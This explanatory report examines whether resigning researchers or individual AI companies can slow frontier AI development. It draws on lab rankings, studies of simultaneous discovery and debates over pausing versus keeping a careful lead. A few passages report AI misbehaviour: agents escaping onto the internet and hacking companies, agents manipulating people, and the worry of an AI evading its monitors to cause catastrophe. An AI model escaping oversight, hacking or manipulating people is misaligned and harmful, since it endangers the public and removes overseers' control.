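# Whether individual critics can slow a technology, and what happens to rival projects when one holds back

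## What is being asked, and who is competing

Scientists and engineers sometimes think that a technology they know how to build is dangerous. They can object to it, leave the work to others, or stay and try to make it safer. Nuclear physicists, biologists and climate scientists have faced this choice, and researchers at the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems face it in 2026. A company or government programme with the same fear can slow down, but its rivals may carry on.

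People who agree about the danger can still act differently. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who remained at Anthropic as head of its work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). AI company employees had also objected as a group in a July 2026 statement.

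In this report, a *critic* is someone able to work on a technology who objects to it being built, or to how others are building it. A *project* is an organisation or state programme trying to build the technology, and the *frontier* is the most advanced capability any project has reached.

### Three questions

Arguments about what critics should do tend to run three questions together:

1. Can one person slow a project?
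2. Can one project slow the frontier?
3. Can either of them cause others to slow?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the rest are no. Suppose only one engineer understands the software that keeps a company's training runs going, and she quits. The company may lose two months, but if it was in third place, the frontier advances as before. Or suppose a leading company halts all its training and a rival overtakes it within weeks. The halt has little direct effect on the frontier, but it may still have given legislators a reason to act, or given the rival's staff an argument to take to their managers. The familiar claim that someone else will build it anyway is about replacement, either of a person within a project or of a project at the frontier. Whether an objection spreads is a separate question, and probably harder to measure.

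People also disagree about whether success means stopping a technology altogether or only delaying it. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a "collective fatalism" in the AI industry, a belief that if people can invent the technology, sooner or later somebody will. If this is true, an indefinite halt is hopeless, but a delay may not be, since "sooner or later" could mean 2027 or 2040.

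The value of a delay depends on when it comes and how people use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the risks of later ones. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about the timing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. He said explicitly that by "pacing" he did not mean halting training or technical progress.

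A third possible aim is to change who builds the technology and with what safeguards, without changing when it arrives. This was part of Amodei's reason for entering the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the question had always included how to build AI as well as whether to build it: how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

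These aims can conflict. A careful researcher who resigns may delay a project by a month but leave a less careful colleague in charge of its safeguards. A careful company at the front can set an example that others copy, but its lead also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei concedes. So it makes little sense to ask whether quitting or pausing "works" without saying which of these outcomes one has in mind.

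### Four terms

The *counterfactual effect* of an act is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. If a resignation delays a model by a month, but a late chip delivery would have delayed it for the same month anyway, the resignation has no counterfactual effect on the timing. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so any claim about a counterfactual effect rests on an argument about what other people would have done. Amodei makes such a claim in Anthropic's founding rationale when he writes that a company run in the right way could bring the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. Checking this would require knowing where Anthropic's researchers, investors and customers would have gone instead.

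*Replaceability* is the degree to which others would do the same work if one person or project did not. An engineer is highly replaceable if the company can hire someone just as good within a week. The same person can be easy to replace in *capabilities work*, which makes AI systems more able, and hard to replace in *safety work*, which makes those systems safer or easier to oversee.

A project's *lead* is how far it is ahead of the next one, measured in months of progress. If one company reaches a capability in March that its nearest rival will reach in May, its lead is two months. The lead gives a first estimate of how much the leader can delay the technology by stopping alone. If the leader stops for good in February and the rival keeps its old speed, the March capability arrives in May, and everything after it is also two months late. The real delay could be shorter if the rival takes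 on the leader's staff and customers and speeds up. It could be longer if the rival depended on *spillover*, the progress a follower makes by learning from or copying the leader, because the rival will slow down once there is nobody ahead to copy.

*Unilateral restraint* means slowing, stopping or withholding work without any promise that rivals will do the same, as when a company cancels a training run without asking anything of others. *Conditional restraint* starts or continues only if named rivals also hold back. Public statements can blur the two. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed unilaterally to one of them, which was to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. This is not restraint, since letting evaluators in slows nothing by itself, but it lets outsiders verify a later promise to slow. The other two steps would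 limit the pace, but they needed other parties: common limits among AI companies in democratic countries, probably with government support, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

### The competition in AI in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable AI models that the public can use. The gaps between them are small, and the order keeps changing. On October 27 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in coding, science, office work and general knowledge, with 58 points. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model had 50 points. Three weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4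 Carbon was third with 60 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 had fallen to fourth with 59.

Which model ranks first depends on the test as well as the month. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on a capabilities index maintained by the research group Epoch AI. For software engineering alone, the Claude model led 167 to 164. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

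Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index, or four months. At that rate, the 2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 is about one month. This estimate is rough, and differences between tests could easily be larger than the gap, but nothing in these rankings suggests that any of the leading companies could stop for half a year and still be ahead.

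All of these scores are for released models, so none of them measures the frontier. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some results from these models are public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years. Nobody outside the companies can say whose unreleased model is ahead or by how much, and the companies may not know either.

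"Holding back" can mean keeping a model for internal use or not training it at all. Mills reports that employees at both companies are debating each option for future frontier models. The first option denies the model to customers, and to competitors who might learn from its outputs, but it need not slow the company. Amodei attributes the sharp acceleration since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and a company can use an unreleased model for this as readily as a released one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

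The developers of *open-weight* models trail the three leaders. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Open-weight models matter a good deal for the question of restraint, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points, compared with 368 for the top model, Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93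 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

The lag depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. The other 29 days are the time that had passed since then, and the lag will keep growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The flagship models for which Raschka gives a figure, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, were between 64 and 175 days behind at launch.

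Other methods give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, a mid-2026 analysis that pooled 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, probably because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. The October revision of the Intelligence Index showed a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or held-out answers, and the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The revision also made other changes, so the move to these tests may not explain the whole increase.

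If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI or Google would probably make up the difference within weeks. If all three stopped, the makers of open-weight models would need three to ten months to match what the three have released, and longer to match what they have kept back. They might need longer still if much of their progress has been spillover from the three companies. Published leads are measured between release dates, so a company that holds back a finished model for safety reasons will appear to be losing ground even if its researchers are as far ahead as ever.

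The companies know how close their rivals are. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed with him within a day. Martin still thought a slowdown was unlikely, because each company saw itself in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wanted to slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage. The companies also had financial reasons not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the leaders spoke.

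### Four views

The dispute over what critics and projects should do came to a head in the autumn of 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA, his label, is short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He was not arguing against pauses as such. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, attacks the essay at length and still grants that the practical differences are smaller than they may at first appear. Amodei is further from both of them, since he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable and wants only a slower pace. Much of the disagreement is about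 what to do while no agreement to pause exists, and four views are in play:

- One objector changes nothing, because if people can build a technology then somebody will.
- Careful people should stay and contribute, because the technology will be safer if they are among those who build it.
- Those who object should stop and speak out whatever their rivals do, which for an employee of an AI company means, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) puts it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, leaving immediately and explaining the danger to the media and governments.
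- Projects should hold back on conditions, for instance by pausing first and resuming if nobody follows, the version that Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*.

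## The view that one objector changes nothing

People who hold this view think that a technology arrives when the science and the economics are ready for it, so a researcher who refuses to help changes little except who gets credit for the result. This is a form of *technological determinism*, the theory that physical facts and economic incentives largely fix the course of technology. In its weak version, an invention will arrive sooner or later, though a resignation could delay it. In its strong version, the invention will arrive at about the same time and in about the same form whatever anyone does.

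### The case for inevitability

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, give the fullest recent statement of this view. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can delay the water with barriers, but it still reaches the valley floor.

This view rests on the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody can build a telescope before someone has learned to grind lenses, and dependencies like this, which nobody designed, limit what people can invent at any given time. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and often several people take it independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham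 Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero and officials who collected taxes.

The other half of the argument is about incentives. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restrained some technologies, such as nuclear power, but they think this is easy when coal or gas will do the same job for nearly the same price. Restraint is harder to test, in their view, without a technology that has no substitute and gives its owners a quick and overwhelming advantage. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit their spread. They put AI in the same class because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work,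 and a country that went without it would fall far behind. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so one generation of abstaining proves little. They conclude that an engineer can hasten the change or choose "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence."

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) had earlier proposed a more careful idea, the *technological completion conjecture*. It states that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom says this could happen even if everyone neglects a line of research for a while, because instruments and general understanding keep improving until the neglected route takes only a tiny effort.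 This makes it harder for a critic to prevent something permanently, since progress in neighbouring fields keeps lowering the number of willing researchers the work requires.

The historical evidence for inevitability consists mostly of simultaneous discoveries, which sociologists call *multiples*. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed about 150. Robert Merton, who founded much of the sociology of science, went further in a 1961 paper that used 264 cases. He argued that multiples are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are exceptions that need explaining. He thought many of these exceptions were multiples that somebody had cut short by publishing first. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton took scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence for this, since people who hurry to publish must believe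 that somebody else is close behind.

### What the lists leave out

A list of multiples, discoveries that several people made independently, proves that several people can have the same idea. It doesn't show how often this happens, because its compilers looked for coincidences and had no reason to record discoveries that only one person made. Merton's argument from anxiety has a similar weakness, since scientists who fear being beaten may hurry whether or not they have rivals.

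To estimate the odds, one has to count the duplicates in a whole population of ideas. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects several such counts. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in a shared database, usually before they publish, so other researchers can see when two teams were working on the same thing. Hill and Stein used this database and found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through, which gives about 2.5% for a whole project. The rate for American patents is far lower. Even if all 1,329 official disputes over who invented something first were real cases of simultaneous invention, they would amount to about 0.02% of the successful applications from those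 years.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. Suppose someone else has a constant chance *p* of publishing it in any given year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is (1 − *p*)^20, which is 67% if *p* is 2% and 54% if *p* is 3%. A typical abandoned idea would therefore more likely than not still be unpublished after 20 years.

But the typical idea is not very important, and important ones attract more people. The protein group with the most submissions in Hill and Stein's data had almost 50 times as many as the median group. If the yearly chance of discovery is 10%, the chance that an idea is still missing after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific knowledge has plenty of redundancy, while its branches and twigs have little. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most fragile, because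 few people are looking for them.

This supports the determinists on their central example, the general capability of AI models. Everyone in the field can see that a more capable model would be valuable, and several rich companies are trying to build one, so there are many potential discoverers. It supports them much less on particular methods. If only three people are pursuing some unfashionable way of overseeing AI systems and all three leave, the method could easily go undeveloped for years.

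Scientists have sometimes been isolated long enough to show how large such gaps can be. American and Soviet mathematicians had limited contact during the Cold War, and their research diverged. Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

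A larger study reaches a conclusion closer to Merton's. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched about 40 million journal articles for papers that had displaced the earlier work they built on, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper and stop citing its sources. They took 12,564 highly cited papers of this kind and counted two or more as a multiple if they had displaced the same predecessor. Merton's model predicted that the sizes of these groups would follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when independent events happen at a constant average rate. Instead they found a long tail, with far more large groups than the model predicted. They still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

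That conclusion is stronger than the method can support. Two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues checked whether a paper and its predecessor belonged to the same field, in a scheme of 292 fields. The probability was 62%, compared with 1.5% by chance, but papers in the same field can contain very different ideas. The study also starts from breakthroughs that happened, so it cannot count any that never did. Li and colleagues add that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen, which is most of what a critic would want to influence.

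Merton was more cautious about inevitability than the people who quote him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he gives two conditions for a discovery to become virtually inevitable: the necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators must be attending to the problem. He notes that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people a problem needs before a solution within a given time becomes likely. He warns that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem too far, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval."

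He was writing about research grants, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. One scientist leaving a crowded problem barely changes when it is solved. But if enough scientists leave, the second condition fails.

### When, by whom and how safely

Even if somebody is certain to build highly capable AI, the date, the builder and the safeguards are still undecided. Bostrom's conjecture concerns the long run and leaves all three open. He also allows that a technology's effects may depend on the order in which inventions arrive and on the laws and institutions around them. People may also obtain a capability and never use it.

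Bostrom later drew practical advice from this. He argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that even if people are bound to develop every possible technology, it is better for a protective technology to come before the destructive one it guards against, and society may be better prepared for a destructive technology that arrives later. He therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls *differential technological development*. He also tells individual researchers not to work on bioweapons at all.

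He expects less from caution by a single actor, and how much less depends on how many others could do the damage. If almost anyone could cause a catastrophe, one person's restraint achieves almost nothing. If a few powerful states or organisations are under pressure to go ahead, one actor's caution "may not help much". It could help when a careful pioneer might notice a hidden danger in time, but only if less careful actors do not rush in afterwards. Frontier AI in 2026 is probably closest to the case of a few powerful actors.

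Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay may be possible, and one of their own examples shows why this matters. They estimate that the computing power for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained it in 2022, to illustrate how quickly invention follows once the conditions are in place. They treat this two-year gap as negligible, and it is short by historical standards, but Amodei's whole case for a slower pace rests on gaining an extra year or two.

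The telephone would presumably have arrived in 1876 without Bell, but Bell got the patent, partly because of the order in which two lawyers filed their papers. Whoever builds a technology first can also decide how to test it and when to sell it. Simultaneous discovery shows that rivals often find the same working principle, but we can infer very little from it about whether they would have taken the same precautions.

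In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes the determinist case more directly. He compares it to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides whom to save before they are born, and gives examples of societies that did not converge. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These examples are a problem for the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They are less useful as a guide to AI, because rival companies are racing to develop it and the Greek craftsmen had no such competition.

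Drago's more recent examples are about steering technology. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. In AI, Google published the design behind today's language models even though keeping it private might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. Drago argues that such choices brought advanced AI closer by decades. The size of that effect is a guess, but he seems right that a few people sped up the technology through decisions the market had not forced on them.

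A few people could not necessarily have delayed the technology, because slowing one down requires everyone near the frontier to hold back, whereas a single willing builder can speed it up. Renewable energy needed large sums from many governments and companies, so it is evidence that organised efforts can steer a technology, but it gives little support to the idea that a lone objector can.

Drago also complains that nobody could prove the determinists wrong. If people leave a technology undeveloped, the determinist can say that its advantages were not decisive or that not enough time has passed, as Barnett and colleagues say about cloning. This is a fair criticism of how they handle past cases. Their prediction about AI is easier to test, at least in principle, because they have said in advance that AI's advantages are decisive.

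He also asks why a company that believes in inevitability needs to recruit. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If an engineer can bring full automation forward by joining, then it will come later if that engineer declines. Barnett and colleagues reply that delay would be bad because automation will bring medical cures and great wealth, but that argument assumes delay is possible.

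The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has a different objection, that the determinist argument treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed when it could grow. Humanity is not very coordinated at present, he says, but if it were better coordinated it could choose which of the possible technologies to develop. Some people are trying to build the tools for this, and he describes a race between them and those who are trying to make human labour worthless. Kulveit also suspects that people who have staked their careers and money on automation will work hard not to see that they have a choice. He may be right about that, but it has no bearing on whether their argument is correct. His point about coordination is relevant, but it is a hope about the future, and a critic who resigns this year has to reckon with the coordination that exists now.

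### How much one departure slows a project

A rough calculation shows how much a single resignation might slow a project. Suppose, as an illustration, that a project employs 1,000 equally good researchers and that its speed grows with the square root of the number of staff. The square root is a simple way to allow for diminishing returns, since people in a large organisation duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers.

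If one researcher leaves and the project never replaces her, its speed falls to √(999/1000) of what it was, a cut of about 0.05%. A programme that would have taken two years (17,520 hours) now takes about nine hours longer. If the project hires an equal replacement after three months, the delay shrinks to about one hour. Without diminishing returns, speed would be proportional to staff, and the delay with no replacement would still be only about 18 hours.

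Now suppose the person who leaves accounts for 5% of the project's speed, and the project needs six months to find someone as good. It loses 5% of six months' progress, or about nine days. If it never finds a replacement, the two-year programme finishes about 38 days late. A hundred ordinary researchers leaving for good would have nearly the same effect.

Delaying one project holds back the frontier by no more than that project's lead over its rivals. If the objecting researcher takes a job at a rival, the rival may gain about as much as the first project loses.

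It is hard to say whether anyone is worth 5%. Drago thinks very few people push the frontier of AI, and he points to Meta's reported offer of more than a billion dollars to one researcher. But an offer like this measures what a person is worth to Meta in its competition with other companies. Most of that value could come from taking the person away from a rival, which would leave the field about where it was. Merton held that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of other scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries. On that account, a key person can be replaced, but it takes time and more people.

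As AI systems take over more of the research, an ordinary researcher will probably contribute even less to its speed. The few people who decide what those systems work on could come to matter more.

For most people at a large project, the claim that one objector changes nothing is nearly true of the direct effect on speed. But the calculation leaves out any effect a departure has on what other people do, and that effect could be far larger than nine hours.

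### Fields that lost a leading scientist

No one has run an experiment in which randomly chosen researchers resign. The closest evidence comes from two studies of what happened to the colleagues and fields of eminent life scientists who died early.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang published the first study, *Superstar Extinction*, in 2010. They identified 112 leading academic scientists who had died prematurely and unexpectedly, and tracked their co-authors. To separate the effect of the death from ordinary career changes, they compared these co-authors with similar co-authors of leading scientists who were still alive. After a death, the co-authors' publication rate, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. The drop was larger for co-authors who had worked on subjects close to the dead scientist's, which suggests that they had lost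 a source of ideas.

If each colleague's output falls by 5 to 8%, the whole project slows by much less than that. Suppose the person who leaves the illustrative 1,000-researcher project has 50 close collaborators, each of whom permanently loses 6.5% of their output. Together they lose about as much as three researchers produce. Counting the person who left, the project is down by about four researchers, and its two-year programme finishes about a day and a half late, which is four times the earlier figure but still a small delay.

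In the second study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined how the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists affected their fields. They grouped papers on closely related topics into small subfields, and compared subfields whose leading scientists had died with similar ones whose leading scientists had lived. The dead scientists' collaborators published about a fifth less in the affected subfields. People who had never worked with the dead scientists published 8 to 9% more, which made up for the decline within about five years. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still active.

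Together, the results fit Clancy's picture of a sturdy trunk and fragile branches. Close colleagues could not fully replace what they had lost, but the subfield did not slow down for long, and it changed direction. This suggests that a prominent critic who hopes to slow a field by leaving it may not slow it for long, because others may move in. The results also count against the strong version of determinism, because the research that followed differed from what the leading scientist's circle had been doing.

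A resignation could set a project back less or more than a death would. Someone who resigns can hand over their work first and go on advising former colleagues, but they can also join a competitor or try to persuade colleagues to leave too. Academic outsiders needed years to enter a subfield, while an AI company can move its own staff onto a problem within days and may already have several people who know the work. Both studies measured publications, which are an imperfect guide to how soon a particular capability arrives. The studies are therefore better evidence about whether a prominent person's colleagues and field can do without them than about how many days a project would lose.

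## The view that careful people should stay and contribute

If one resignation sets a project back by nine hours, a worried researcher may decide that there is no point in leaving. It doesn't follow that staying does any good. People who recommend staying need a further claim, that careful people can make a technology safer even if they can't stop it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Unless governments agree on a worldwide halt, somebody will build the technology.
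2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who is ahead when it arrives.
3. A lead over rivals buys time for safety work.
4. If careful people and careful projects drop out, careless ones will set the pace.

Supporters of this view conclude that careful people should stay, help a careful project keep its lead, and make sure it uses that lead to work on safety. The main recent defence is Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026), which is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Alexander thinks human survival may depend on how companies handle it.

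### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander takes the names of his plans from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, according to Semafor, calls on the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. The group distinguishes several plans, which Alexander merges into two.

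His Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. People would use the time to work on alignment, find ways to raise human intelligence, or strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

Plan C is for a world in which nobody manages to arrange a global pause. Suppose two companies that take alignment seriously are two months ahead of the nearest company that doesn't. They keep going until their models are on the brink of superintelligence, and then agree to stop. They spend the next two months entirely on alignment research, which Alexander calls "burning the lead". Just before the third company catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Alexander wants the companies to stop only at the last moment so that they can do the research with the most advanced models. He admits that this is dangerous and that they would have to get many subtle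 points right, but he can't think of a better plan for such a world.

He says that Plan C was the conventional wisdom among people worried about AI until about 2023, because a global pause looked so unlikely. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, these people rightly put more effort into Plan A. He now thinks they have gone too far, and that some of them would give up the chance of carrying out Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A, or none at all.

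His case against telling everyone to quit follows from what Plan C requires. The leading companies have to care about alignment, be as far ahead as possible, have good alignment teams, and give up their lead to do alignment research when the time comes. If a careful company stops early, it loses its lead. If its worried employees quit, including those who work on alignment, it has a weaker team for that research and fewer people who would insist on doing it.

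A campaign for resignations could make a global pause more likely and still do harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause, *g* the chance that things go well if there is one, and *c* the chance that they go well if there isn't. The total chance of a good outcome is *pg* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If *p* is 10%, *g* is 90% and *c* is 40%, the total is 45%, and 36 of those 45 percentage points come from cases without a pause. If the campaign raises *p* to 12% but lowers *c* to 35%, the total falls to about 42%.

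The answer changes under a more pessimistic view of alignment. If *c* is only 5%, the total starts at 13.5%. A campaign that raises *p* to 12% and lowers *c* to 4% raises the total to about 14.3%. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless in a race have little to lose by wrecking Plan C, which probably explains much of the dispute.

The example assumes that resignations raise *p* and lower *c*, and people disagree about both. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA reduces even the chance of a global pause. Mowshowitz accepts that a pause is unlikely and that many of the good outcomes happen without one, which he considers Alexander's best point. But he tentatively expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C as well. This seems plausible, since an alarmed public could press the remaining companies to be more careful.

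Alexander had made part of this case four years earlier, in a post called *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He opened with a section called *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which imagines oil companies and environmental activists as one friendly community who go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like this in 2022, with two of the biggest safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies that led in capabilities. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace summarised his reasons for not fighting the companies: efforts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, and criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would reach advanced AI first.

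The newer essay keeps the claim that criticism falls on the wrong companies, and adds what the careful companies should do with their lead. This makes the position easier to test than it was in 2022, because readers can now ask whether the careful companies will stop as well as whether it is good to have them in front.

### Whether it matters who is ahead

One problem with saying that somebody will build superintelligence anyway is that the careful company is one of the builders. Anthropic had the top-ranked public model in November 2026, so its rivals were racing partly against Anthropic. If its work brings superintelligence closer, governments have less time to negotiate a global pause, which is Alexander's first choice. The leads in December 2026 suggest that its work directly shortens that time by weeks. Spillover and competitive pressure could make the effect larger, but nobody has measured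 by how much.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, raises a different objection to the claim that risk depends on who is ahead. If they are right, a careful winner is as deadly as a careless one. The claim is also much weaker if alignment is easy, because then even a careless company would manage it. Plan C makes most sense if alignment is too hard for a company that barely tries, but possible for one that spends a few months on it with very capable models.

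Alexander has said something close to this in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He would ask how hard alignment would be for 10,000 copies of a future model working on it for a subjective century, rather than divide the possibilities into "alignment is easy" and "alignment is hard". He says he is assuming a slow takeoff, meaning about a year in which each major jump in capability takes months, before any period in which such jumps take days. Without that year, a company might have no chance to notice that it should stop.

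This view depends partly on whether the companies differ enough for it to matter which one is ahead. CA23 (2026), an anonymous critic of Anthropic, thinks the company's plan is deeply flawed, but grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that its models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. These concessions carry some weight because they come from an opponent. But Anthropic has had incidents too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post written for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and in July began hacking other companies. They say Anthropic's agents manipulated people in a similar incident.

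Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Alexander's plan. He compares the plan to a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he calls openly domineering and jingoistic. The two differ completely in tone, but Buterin thinks both rest on the same argument, that the technology is dangerous and our side can be trusted with it, so our side had better get there first. Any competitor can make this argument, including a Chinese company competing with American ones or a careless company competing with a careful one.

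Buterin takes his standard from an essay Alexander wrote in the 2010s, which called logical debate an *asymmetric weapon* because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, since a bad person can punch as hard as a good one. Buterin argues that racing is symmetric too. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and if everyone raced because they trusted themselves, the result would just be a race. He adds that both sides in an ordinary conflict may have good reasons to think they are right, so people should take little comfort from feeling sure that they are the good side.

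In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says he favours bargaining too, since a global pause and a pause among careful companies would both be bargains. He accepts that the companies might fail to reach one, but rejects the idea that people should then press the better side to surrender on its own. He offers analogies from war and party politics, which Pace disputes.

This is a reasonable answer to the question of what to do after bargaining has failed, but outsiders can't use it to identify the careful companies. Burning the lead would identify them, because a company that didn't believe in the danger would have no reason to give up months of advantage. But until that final step, companies that will stop and companies that won't are all building as fast as they can, and employees of either could give the same reasons for staying. Buterin's objection is strong against the years of racing and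 much weaker against the pause that is supposed to follow.

### What a lead pays for

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes the case that safety costs money and time, which only a company with some room to spare can afford. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, worries mainly about an AI that evades the systems monitoring it for long enough to cause a disaster, for example with biological weapons. A company can reduce this risk by monitoring its models more closely during training, or by delaying whenever something looks dangerous. Both are costly, so the company needs a lead over at least the trailing companies and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the others would catch up and every company would take more risks. (Mechanize, the automation company whose founders say that AI's future is already written, sponsored his post. He says that his views are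 independent of it.)

Decker explains how a company with a lead could afford to be careful, but his argument doesn't imply that it will be. The company could use its lead to win more customers instead. He expects costly safety measures to come from ideological motives, so whether a company adopts them depends heavily on what the people in charge believe.

The lead may also be very short. According to CA23, Anthropic will probably have less than a month to use up. A joint pause by the careful companies would give more time, perhaps months if Google counts as one of them and only weeks if it doesn't.

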